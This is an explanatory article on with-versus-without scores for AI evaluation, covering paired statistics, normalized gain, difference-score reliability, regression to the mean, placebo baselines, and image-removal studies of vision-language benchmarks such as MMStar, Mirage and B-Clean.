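# With-versus-without scores: measuring what a resource adds to a model's performance

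## How a with-versus-without score is built and what it can show

A with-versus-without score measures how much a resource adds to performance on a test. An evaluator runs an AI model on the same questions with and without the resource, then subtracts one score from the other. The resource can be almost anything the evaluator can supply or withhold, such as a photograph that goes with a question, a passage of text, a web search tool, a hint, or a file of instructions. In some studies the resource is an AI model, and a person takes the test with or without its help. Some authors call the difference "uplift", a word that comes from trials of this kind.

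The aided score, A, is the score with the resource, and the unaided score, U, is the score without it. The gain, also called lift or delta, is A − U, in percentage points. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly with a search tool and 40% without one has a gain of 20 points. The baseline condition is everything the model or person has, and is told, when the evaluator withholds the resource.

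Subtracting one score from the other is easy, but what the result shows depends on the baseline condition, how much room the test left for a difference, and why the resource raised the score. Statisticians and educational psychologists studied these problems long before language models existed, and most of the tools below come from them.

### The gain as an average causal effect

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the usual formal account of an "effect" and credits its main ideas to the statistician Donald Rubin. A unit u, such as a person or a plot of land, could receive either a treatment t or a control c. Y_t(u) is the outcome the unit would show under the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the outcome under the control. The causal effect of t on u is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal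 Inference. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one.

An experimenter can get around the problem in two ways. The first is to assume that the unit stays the same over time and that one trial doesn't affect the next. Holland's example is a light switch. After flicking it on and off, most people will think they know both values for the room, at least if the bulb hadn't been flickering by itself beforehand. The second is to average over many units. The expected value of Y_t − Y_c equals the expected value of Y_t minus the expected value of Y_c, so one group of units can supply the first average and another group the second, provided that nothing about the units determines which group they join.

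The unit of comparison is one question put to one model, and every question can be run both with and without the resource. The model's internal parameters stay fixed and the evaluator opens a fresh session for each run, so nothing carries over from one condition to the other. Trials with people usually compare groups instead, because people who have seen a hint cannot unsee it. However, most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, even when nothing has changed.

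The average of Y_t − Y_c over the questions is A − U. The gain is therefore the average causal effect of the resource, but only if nothing else differs between the two conditions. If the aided run also has a longer time limit or a more detailed prompt, the gain is the combined effect of all these differences.

Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is "always relative to another cause", so a photograph's contribution to a score depends on what replaces it. "Without the photograph" could mean the bare question, the question with a grey rectangle, the question with an instruction to guess, or a question that still mentions "the picture above". In the last case, some models will decline to answer, and the grader will mark the refusal as wrong. Suppose a model scores 60% with the photograph. If it scores 40% without the photograph when told to guess and 25% when free to decline, the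 gain is 20 points against the first baseline and 35 against the second.

### Four outcomes per question

When the model answers every question in both conditions, each question falls into one of four cells. Here are invented figures for a model Y on 200 questions:

| | Right with the resource | Wrong with the resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right without it** | 70 (right in both) | 10 (lost) |
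| **Wrong without it** | 50 (gained) | 70 (wrong in both) |

The unaided score is (70 + 10)/200, or 40%, and the aided score is (70 + 50)/200, or 60%. The 70 questions that Y answers correctly either way enter both scores and cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

gain = (gained − lost) / n = (50 − 10) / 200 = 20 points.

Very different tables produce this same figure. A resource that fixes 40 answers and breaks none has a gain of 20 points, and so does one that fixes 80 and breaks 40. Anyone deciding whether to turn the resource on for every user would want to know which case they have, but they can't tell from the two scores alone.

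The cells also determine how precise the gain is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error of a score is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_U²). For two scores on the same questions Miller recommends a paired calculation, which takes the difference on each question first and looks at how much those differences vary. With right-or-wrong grading each difference is +1 (gained), −1 (lost) or 0, and his formula comes down to

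SE = √( [ (gained + lost)/n − ((gained − lost)/n)² ] / n ),

leaving aside a correction that hardly matters for 200 questions. For model Y this gives 3.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) that runs from about 13 to 27 points. The unpaired formula gives 4.9 points and an interval from about 10 to 30.

Pairing helps because some questions are easy and some hard in both conditions, and that shared variation drops out of the difference. The variance of the paired difference is the unpaired variance minus twice the covariance of the two scores. If the two conditions have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule, since it requires nothing extra and the paired variance can fall to zero when the scores vary exactly together. Pairing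 does not always narrow the interval, but the paired interval is still the accurate one when it is wider. In the version with 80 gained and 40 lost, the paired standard error is 5.3 points, larger than the unpaired one, because the questions that the model answered correctly without the resource were less likely than the rest to be answered correctly with it.

To find out only whether there is any effect, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which ignores the two cells where the conditions agree and checks whether the gained and lost counts differ by more than a fair coin would produce. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and recommended against the traditional exact one, which is too cautious. They prefer the large-sample version or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the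 observed split.

Test questions often come in groups, especially in with-versus-without tests, where one document or instruction file may serve ten questions. A poor document lowers the scores on all ten, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Miller gives a clustered standard error for such cases. On one reading-comprehension test, it was three times as large as the standard error that treats the questions as independent.

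The other complication is that a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Miller works through an illustration in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If this model gets a resource that has no effect, a question that it answers correctly with probability x will land in the "gained" cell with probability x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over an even spread. Out of 200 questions, about 33 will therefore look gained and another 33 lost. The two cells cancel on average, so the gain itself is not biased, but the number of gained questions is not the number that the resource helped.

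Running each question several times per condition and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's illustration, two runs per question cut the variance of a single score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can cut it by at most two thirds, because the questions still differ in difficulty. The variance of a paired gain can fall further. If the resource shifts the model's chance of success by about the same amount on every question, the differences in difficulty cancel and nearly all the remaining variance is run-to-run noise, so four runs cut it to about a quarter. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that governs how random its choices are. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly may then do so every time, so the score would no longer reflect its performance at the original temperature.

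### Ceiling, floor and the choice of scale

A model that scores 90% unaided can gain at most 10 points from any resource, while one that scores 40% can gain up to 60. Scores show a ceiling effect when they are so close to the maximum that a real effect cannot show up fully, and a floor effect when the same happens at the bottom. A harmful resource cannot lower a score that is already zero. If grading is pass or fail, a helpful resource may also leave that score unchanged, even when it turns hopeless attempts into nearly complete ones. On multiple-choice tests, the effective floor is usually the guessing rate, which is 20% for five options.

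A model that fails both with and without a resource has a gain near zero, and so does a model that succeeds both with and without it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) base their critique in *Beyond Gain* on this fact. They add that even a high unaided score is ambiguous, because the model may have the capability in question or the test may never have required it.

Physics teachers met the ceiling problem when they tried to compare courses whose students started at different levels. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test results from before and after teaching in 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. He divided each course's average gain by the largest gain it could have had. In the notation used here this is

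normalized gain = (A − U) / (1 − U),

with the scores as fractions. It is the share of the remaining room that the resource closes, or equivalently the share by which it cuts the error rate. Traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23 and courses built around discussion and hands-on activity averaged 0.48.

Across the 62 courses, Hake found that the raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the starting score, so classes that began low tended to look better taught. For the normalized gain, the correlation was +0.02. He calls the normalized gain a rough measure, and he calculated it from class averages. He also acknowledges that his sample was skewed, since instructors with disappointing results seldom send them in. Results from physics classes can't show whether the near-zero correlation would hold for language models and instruction files, but *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a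 benchmark of instruction files for AI agents, reports the normalized gain beside the raw gain.

Two other scales are common. The ratio A/U gives the aided score as a multiple of the unaided one. The log-odds difference is the log-odds of the aided score minus that of the unaided score, where the log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows all four scales for three invented models, each scored with and without the same resource.

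| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided → aided | 90% → 95% | 40% → 60% | 10% → 22% |
| Gain in points | 5 | **20** | 12 |
| Normalized gain | **0.50** | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Ratio A/U | 1.06 | 1.50 | **2.20** |
| Log-odds difference | 0.75 | 0.81 | **0.93** |

Y gains the most points, X has the largest normalized gain because the resource halves its errors, and Z ranks first on both the log-odds scale and the ratio. The four rows disagree because they measure benefit differently, not because of arithmetic errors or too little data.

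The measures disagree because each stays constant under a different assumption about how the resource works. If the resource adds correct answers equal to a fixed share of all the questions on the test, the gain in points will be the same for every model. If it corrects a fixed share of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong, without making any right answers wrong, the normalized gain will be the same for every model. A constant ratio means that the resource multiplies the success rate, which cannot hold at every starting score (2.2 times X's 90% is 198%). A constant log-odds difference means that it multiplies the odds. Under that assumption, the help that took Z from 10% to 22% would take X from 90% to just under 96%, so a gain of 12 points near the bottom of the scale counts the same as a gain of 6 near the top.

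Normalized gain corrects for how little room strong models have to improve, but for those models a few answers can change it a lot. On a test of 200 questions, X fails only 20 without the resource. If the resource causes no new errors, X's normalized gain depends only on those 20 questions, and each one it corrects adds 0.05. For Y, which fails 120, each corrected answer adds less than 0.01. Normalized gain also scores equal rises and falls differently. A rise from 90% to 95% gives +0.50, while a fall from 95% to 90% gives −1.00. It is undefined for a model that starts at 100%.

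The four-outcome table avoids some of this. Of the 120 questions that Y gets wrong unaided, it gets 50 (42%) right with the resource. Of the 80 that it gets right unaided, it gets 10 (about 13%) wrong with the resource. The normalized gain of 0.33 combines these two rates into one figure. An evaluator who has the paired answers can report both rates, along with A and U.

### Why differences are noisier than scores

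Besides measuring the average gain, people often want to rank models by how much they benefit, or to identify the people a tool helps most. These uses depend on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that reflects true differences between the models or people rather than measurement error. At a reliability of 1, repeating the test would produce the same ranking, while at 0 the ranking is pure chance.

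A difference between two reliable scores can be quite unreliable. If the aided and unaided scores have equal variance, then

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, writes the same formula with the numerator and denominator both doubled. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7, the result is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If each score has a variance of 1, then 0.8 of it is true variation and 0.2 is error. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the true variation, because the units that do well in one condition mostly do well in the other, but the two error variances add up to 0.4. The total variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6, so two thirds of it is error.

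Language models that do well with a search tool also tend to do well without it, so A and U will usually correlate highly across models. A ranking of models by gain will therefore be much less reliable than a ranking by either A or U.

The classic attack on difference scores is Cronbach and Furby's *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970). They concluded that gain scores are seldom useful, even with statistical corrections, and they applied this argument to any difference between two variables, not only change over time. For most purposes, they recommended keeping the two scores separate and asking how the later score depends on the earlier one. The exception is estimating the average effect in a group, for which the simple difference between the two means is the best estimate available.

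An effect can be well established on average and still be nearly useless for telling units apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, discuss the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. One large project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories found the effect in every attempt. Yet tasks of this kind rank individuals poorly, partly for the same reason that they replicate so well. If everybody slows down by a similar amount, the average slowdown is easy to detect, but there is little true variation to rank. The teaching notes *Critique of Difference Scores* describe the extreme case, in which the true score does not change at all. The difference between two measurements is then just one error minus another, and its reliability is zero. Adding the same true benefit to every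 unit would leave that reliability at zero, even though the benefit is real.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996) replied in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that the case against difference scores rests on unfavourable assumptions. When the two scores are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if their variances are also equal. If the scores in one condition spread twice as widely as in the other, the reliability in the example above rises from 0.33 to 0.55. A treatment that works may well change the spread, since it rarely helps everyone equally. They also pointed out that errors in the two measurements may be positively correlated, in which case the usual formula understates the reliability of the difference.

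The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mohiyeddini, a critic of difference scores, accepts that they can be reliable when the component scores are reliable and true change varies a lot between units. He objects that most published studies report neither the reliabilities nor the correlation, so readers can't tell whether the difference scores are reliable. This dispute does not affect a with-versus-without score when it is used to report the mean gain over many questions. A claim that one model benefits more than another needs the standard error of that comparison or, better, a second measurement.

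### Regression to the mean

An extreme score is usually due partly to luck, and the same luck is unlikely to recur. When units are measured again, unusually low scores therefore tend to rise and unusually high ones tend to fall, even if nobody did anything to the units in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean affects with-versus-without scores whenever someone uses the unaided result to choose what to test next. An evaluator might run a model once without the resource, keep only the questions it failed, and then run those with the resource. For the earlier model, whose chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the average chance of success on a second attempt at the failed questions is 1/3. This is because the failures include many questions that the model gets right fairly often. A resource that does nothing would therefore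 appear to raise the score on this subset from 0% to 33%. If the evaluator instead kept only the questions the model answered correctly, the same resource would appear to lower the score from 100% to 67%.

The problem is easy to fix by discarding the run used to choose the questions and measuring the unaided score again. The same care is needed when choosing models or people by their low unaided scores and, less obviously, when comparing gain with starting level. Bad luck in the unaided run lowers U and raises A − U, so error alone makes low starters appear to benefit more. Cronbach and Furby warned of this "spurious advantage" for people with low first scores, which would make the size of their gain a poor basis for selecting them.

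### Three readings of the same gain

A gain can be large, precise and free of selection effects without showing what the resource did. The resource may have supplied something the model lacked, which the model then used. Three concepts help to distinguish this explanation from the alternatives.

Reliance means that the output depends on the resource, whether or not the resource makes answers correct more often. A model that copies a false date out of a document relies on the document. Reliance can be heavy even when the gain is zero, as when the resource makes 60 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong. Some reliance does not show up even in the four-outcome table, because the resource moves the model from one wrong answer to another. A positive gain that is too large to be noise is therefore evidence of reliance on some questions, but the lack of a gain is poor evidence against reliance.

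In elicitation, the resource brings out a capability the model already had and supplies no missing information. For example, a reminder to check units contains no facts about any particular physics problem. If the reminder raises the score, the model could already do the physics, and the unaided score understated its ability. This gain counts as a contribution if the goal is to get better answers, but for someone measuring what the model can do, it reveals a flaw in the baseline condition, and a better prompt might have made the resource unnecessary.

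Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers reach the model through its training data or through the resource itself. A model that saw the questions in training can answer them closed-book, meaning without documents or tools. This raises the unaided score and shrinks the gain, so a useful document looks unnecessary. A resource that contains the answers raises the aided score and inflates the gain. Li and colleagues call such a resource a "hidden answer key". A benchmark can have both problems at once, and the gain may then look normal.

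A placebo control separates some of these possibilities. It is a third condition that supplies something of the same form as the resource but without its useful content: a passage of equal length on another subject, a search tool that returns irrelevant pages, an unrelated photograph. If P is the score with the placebo, the gain splits into two parts:

A − U = (A − P) + (P − U).

Suppose model Y scores 40% with no document, 52% with an irrelevant document as a placebo, and 60% with the real one. Then 12 of the 20 points gained came with having any document, perhaps because the longer prompt led the model to work more carefully, and only 8 depended on what the document said. The 12 points look like elicitation. Without the placebo, an evaluator would have credited all 20 points to the document's content.

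Irrelevant text can distract a model and lower its placebo score. If P had come out at 30%, A − P would be 30 points, which is more than the whole gain and would overstate how much the real document helps. The results should therefore include both P and U. A placebo also can't detect a leak through the resource, because a document that contains the answers will beat an irrelevant one just as a helpful document would. Finding a leak requires reading the document or testing the model on new questions whose answers the document cannot contain.

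A null test is a simpler check that needs no substitute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one that compares two samples from the same model, where the true effect is known to be zero. For a with-versus-without score, this would mean running the unaided condition twice and treating one run as if it were aided. With 200 questions, each asked once per run, the "gain" will often be 4 points or more in either direction.

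## Images: the same question with and without the picture

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and developers usually test them with questions about a picture, such as a diagram, a photograph or a medical scan. Deleting the picture gives an unaided score at almost no cost. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, turned this comparison into a named measure, multi-modal gain (MG), and added a companion, multi-modal leakage (ML):

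MG = S_v − S_wv

ML = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

S_v is the model's score with the image and S_wv is its score without it, so MG is A − U. S_t is the score of the underlying text-only language model before any training on images.

### A third score from the text-only model

Most developers build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a trained language model, then training the combination on pictures with accompanying text. If the combined model answers more questions correctly without the pictures than the original language model did, the improvement must come from that extra training. Chen and colleagues suspected that the training data included test questions, and that models were reproducing memorized answers when the pictures were withheld.

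The third score divides the unaided score into what the language model could already do and what the extra training added. The table shows this split for three models of the time on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures. Random choice scores 22.1% on MMMU.

| Model | Text-only model (S_t) | Without image (S_wv) | With image (S_v) | MG | ML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
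| Gemini Pro Vision | 42.9 | 39.4 | 44.4 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 25.7 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 1.2 | 17.9 |

With images, Sphinx-X-MoE and Gemini Pro Vision scored about the same. But Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 19 points higher than the text-only model it was built on, lost only 1.2 points when the images were removed.

Many questions can be answered without the picture, such as what shape "the round dirt circle" is or what the capital of Nebraska is. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a school science test, at least six of eight large text-only models gave the correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, MMStar. They pooled 22,401 questions from six existing tests, dropped those that more than two of the eight text-only models got right, and had human reviewers choose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. GPT-4V scored highest of the 16 vision-language models tested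 on MMStar, with 57.1%. Average leakage was 1.9 points, the lowest of the seven benchmarks they compared.

These models are out of date, but their scores show how refusals distort both measures. The text-only model Qwen-7B scored 7.6% on SEED, a test about everyday images, where random choice scores 24.3%. A score that far below chance usually means that the model declined to answer or replied in a form the grader couldn't read. With two worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 32.6%. Monkey-Chat, a vision-language model built on Qwen-7B, scored 36.1% on SEED without images. Its leakage is 28.5 points when measured from Qwen-7B's score without examples, as Chen and colleagues did, but 3.5 points when measured from the score with examples. For Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU, using the text-only model's score with examples cuts leakage from 17.9 points to 8.5. Two examples in a prompt can't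 make a model memorize a benchmark, so much of the reported leakage was probably a greater readiness to pick an option.

A low unaided score also inflated the gain on MMStar. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with images, and its gain of 43.6 points was the highest of all, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of effective multimodal training. Its unaided score was therefore 13.5%, well below the 24.6% expected from random choice. InternLM-XComposer2 scored 55.4% with images and 27.3% without, a gain of 28.1 points. GPT-4V's gain was 15.5 points larger, although its score with images was only 1.7 points higher.

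### Hidden losses and small gains

Goyal (2026) objects in *The Expense of Seeing* that the "max" in the leakage formula hides any damage that multimodal training does to the language model. For example, Gemini Pro Vision without images scored 3.5 points below the text-only Gemini Pro on MMMU, and 3.2 points below it on average over six benchmarks. The formula turns such losses into zeros, whereas reporting S_wv − S_t with its sign would show them. Their cause would still be uncertain, because Gemini Pro Vision would not run without an image and Chen and colleagues had to give it a plain grey one.

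Goyal also objects to the gain itself, because removing information from a model does not show how well the model extracts that information when it is there. In particular, the gain can be near zero because the model fails both with and without the picture.

*Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents HR-Bench, a test with 200 questions about small details in very large (8K) images. Eight models gained an average of 10.3 points from seeing the image, compared with 48.7 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The paper attributes the small gain to poor scores with the image. One of the models, Yi-VL-34B, scored 39.0% with the image, a gain of 3.4 points. People scored 86.8%, so the pictures held the answers, but many models shrink every image to a few hundred pixels a side before processing it, which blurs the details. Accuracy rose substantially when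 the researchers added written descriptions of the relevant objects that did not state the answer.

LLaVA-1.5-7B had a similarly small gain on ScienceQA, 4.6 points, but it already scored 64.1% without the image. A small gain over a high no-image score suggests that the text revealed much of the answer. When both scores are near chance and people do well, the model is probably failing to perceive the image. Goyal proposes measuring that failure directly by replacing the picture with text that contains the same relevant information, then subtracting the with-image score from the with-text score. He reports no experiments, but the descriptions in HR-Bench are close to the text he proposes.

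### The Mirage study

By 2026 the models were far stronger and had largely stopped refusing to answer when the picture was missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes a picture nobody supplied and expresses no doubt. On its 200 questions about non-existent images, leading models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked, without a photograph, for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro invented one and added that the plate was from Texas.

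They then measured how well such answers score on six benchmarks, using GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and general video, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine more broadly. In the unaided condition, they deleted the images or video frames and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the instruction to answer from the image. They define the mirage-score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, or U/A.

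Without the images, the four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top. In all 24 model-benchmark pairs, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

Asadi and colleagues give exact counts for MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them (829 of 1,730 questions), a gain of 28.1 points and a mirage-score of 63%. But each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random without the images would still score about 25%. If it also scored 76.0% with images, its gain would be 51 points and its mirage-score 33%. Subtracting chance from both of GPT-5.1's scores leaves 51.0 points with images and 22.9 without, so it kept 45% of its above-chance accuracy when the images were removed. The table gives the same calculation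 for the two other benchmarks with published counts, both of which have five options.

| GPT-5.1 on | Chance | Without images | With images | Gain | Mirage-score | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 | 71% | 57% |

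Chance matters even more for VQA-RAD, where every question is yes or no. A model that scored 75% with the scans and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage-score of 67%. Its unaided accuracy of 50% would also exceed its gain of 25 points, so on this test the headline comparison holds for any model that guesses without the scans. The comparison is meaningful for the three tests in the table, where the unaided scores are about twice what guessing would earn. MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, and MicroVQA's questions had been screened for language shortcuts, but these filters evidently did not work for later models.

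Asadi and colleagues got the most extreme result by training Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out test, the model outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test in its original training.

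The small model had studied 100,000 examples of how the people and software behind this benchmark phrase questions and distribute answers, and the radiologists had not, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better at radiology. The result does show that an unaided score depends on how much effort went into raising it. An ordinary model's score without images is a lower bound on the score achievable from the text alone, and a gain calculated from it may credit the images with points that a better-trained model could have earned without them.

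Images also help much more in some domains than in others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared ten domains, including chest X-rays, invoices and video frames, and found that adding the image raised scores by between 1.2 and 77.3 points.

### Silent removal and announced removal

Asadi and colleagues had removed the images without telling the model, and the prompt still referred to them. Evaluators looking for questions that don't need a picture more often tell the model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. To compare the two methods, Asadi's team reran GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM with an added notice that "the image has been removed for this question" and a request for its best guess, with reasons.

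Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 did better under silent removal in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, better under announced removal in 5, and equally well in 2. A fair coin would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a thousand tries.

The unaided score changed, and so did the gain, even though the model, the questions and the withheld pictures were the same. A gain from images is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator publishes the exact wording of the baseline prompt.

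Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes a picture exists. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose a related distinction between answers that come straight from cues in the text and answers that come from an imagined picture represented inside the model. Both accounts are still hypotheses. The guessing experiment covered one model, and the added text combined a notice that the picture had been removed, an invitation to guess and a request for reasons, any of which could have lowered the score. Running the same questions with only the notice, and again with only the request for reasons, would help separate their effects.

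Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that its training data included the benchmark or questions in its style. The researchers also ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because high effort without images sometimes sent it into endless loops. They saw no significant difference between the two effort settings on the datasets they checked. If the lower setting did have an effect, it probably lowered the score without images and made the gain from images look larger.

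The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Removing the image without telling the model reproduces what happens when an upload fails unnoticed. Telling the model that the image is missing shows what it can knowingly work out from the text. To find out how much of a benchmark is answerable without pictures, the evaluator should try several prompt wordings and take the highest score achieved without the image, because a lower score means the model missed something it could have worked out from the text.

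Ahmed and colleagues replaced the correct image with three placebo-like substitutes: an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. A wrong chest X-ray keeps the prompt in its usual form and removes only the evidence about this particular patient. The substitute must not help answer the question, though. The researchers checked 3,000 same-domain pairs and found 2 in which the substitute plausibly showed what the question asked about.

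They used these substitutes to study why models answer anyway, and they trace the habit to training. The usual training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer. Under that objective, the best possible model that ignores the image falls short of the best possible model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

In this formula, A is the answer (not the aided score), V is the image and Q is the question. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If four options are equally likely given the question and the image identifies the right one, the image provides 2 bits of information. If the text already rules out two of the options, the image provides 1 bit, and if the text reveals the answer, the image provides none. So when the answers to many training questions can be predicted from the text, training does little to reward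 the model for using the image. Training data also rarely include questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model isn't taught to object.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained models to decline in such cases. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The model they tested on MMStar stayed within one point of its original accuracy when it had the right image. This is a clear improvement in behaviour, but it would distort a with-versus-without score. A model that declines whenever the picture is missing scores near zero without it, so its gain rises to nearly its full accuracy, although it reads pictures no better than before. Comparing its gain with a guessing model's gain would repeat the problem with GPT-4V on MMStar. The evaluator can avoid this by requiring an answer in both conditions or by reporting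 how often each model declines.

### B-Clean and the effect of selecting on failures

Asadi and colleagues also propose a fix called B-Clean. The evaluator runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and scores all the models with images on the remaining questions. They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it removed 74–77% of the questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

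The last figure is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter itself could produce a score this low, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 cannot read microscope images at all.

B-Clean removed many questions only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guess independently on a five-option test, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those even if the text held no clues. With four options, the figure is 58%. The actual removal rates were well above these, so the text does help, but the 77% should be compared with 49%, not zero. The problem grows with the number of models. With ten independent guessers, B-Clean would remove 89% of a five-option test. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which would lower these figures somewhat.

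Selecting on failures also changes the score expected by chance. The filter kept only the 240 MicroVQA questions that every model got wrong without the images, so every model's unaided score on them is 0%. If GPT-5.1 guessed afresh, it would score about 20%, the regression to the mean described earlier. If it ignored the images and repeated its previous answers, it would score 0% again. A model that makes no use of the images could therefore score anywhere from 0% to 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, or 37 correct answers, where fresh guessing would give 48, plus or minus about 6. This result is consistent with guessing, repeated text-based errors, or some real use of the images on hard questions.

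Subtracting the published counts for the filtered test from those for the full test gives GPT-5.1's gain on the questions that B-Clean removed, assuming the model gave the same with-image answers in both tests.

| GPT-5.1 on | Questions kept | Gain on kept questions | Questions removed | Gain on removed questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 | 67.1 | 1,302 | 15.3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 | 41.1 | 1,486 | 14.9 |
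| MicroVQA | 240 | 15.4 | 802 | 18.5 |

Filtering inflates the measured gain on the kept questions, because the unaided score there is zero by design, and deflates it on the removed ones, because they include GPT-5.1's lucky guesses. The filter still seems to work on MMMU-Pro, where allowing for a 25% chance score on the kept questions would leave a gain of about 42 points, far more than on the removed ones. On MicroVQA, however, the images helped GPT-5.1 at least as much on the questions that B-Clean removed, which account for 148 of its net gain of 185 correct answers on the full test. The filtered score is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5.1 can use microscope images, since the filter discarded most of the evidence that it does. Questions with a wrong answer key would also tend to survive the filter, because models seldom pick the same wrong answer as the key.

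Asadi and colleagues warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the filtering. They report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks after filtering, with new gaps of 2.0 points on 514 questions and 1.1 points on 428. With so few questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so neither new ranking is reliable. The stronger result is that GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

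A better version of the filter would run each model without images several times and remove the questions it gets right more often than chance. It would then measure the score without images again on the remaining questions and report the gain over that baseline. Choosing the questions with a separate set of models would also help.

Even a perfect filter would not show whether a model relies on the picture when it has one. A question may be impossible to answer from text alone, and the model may still ignore the picture and get it wrong. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to detect this from the internal activity of two open models while the image was present. They classed an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words without the image, and as image-based if the model said, without the image, that it could not tell. Using the internal activity, simple classifiers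 distinguished the two classes better than chance. They did substantially worse when the researchers instead used the B-Clean criterion to label image-based answers. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true label for any answer, but it suggests that whether a question can be answered without the image is a poor proxy for whether the model used the image to answer it.

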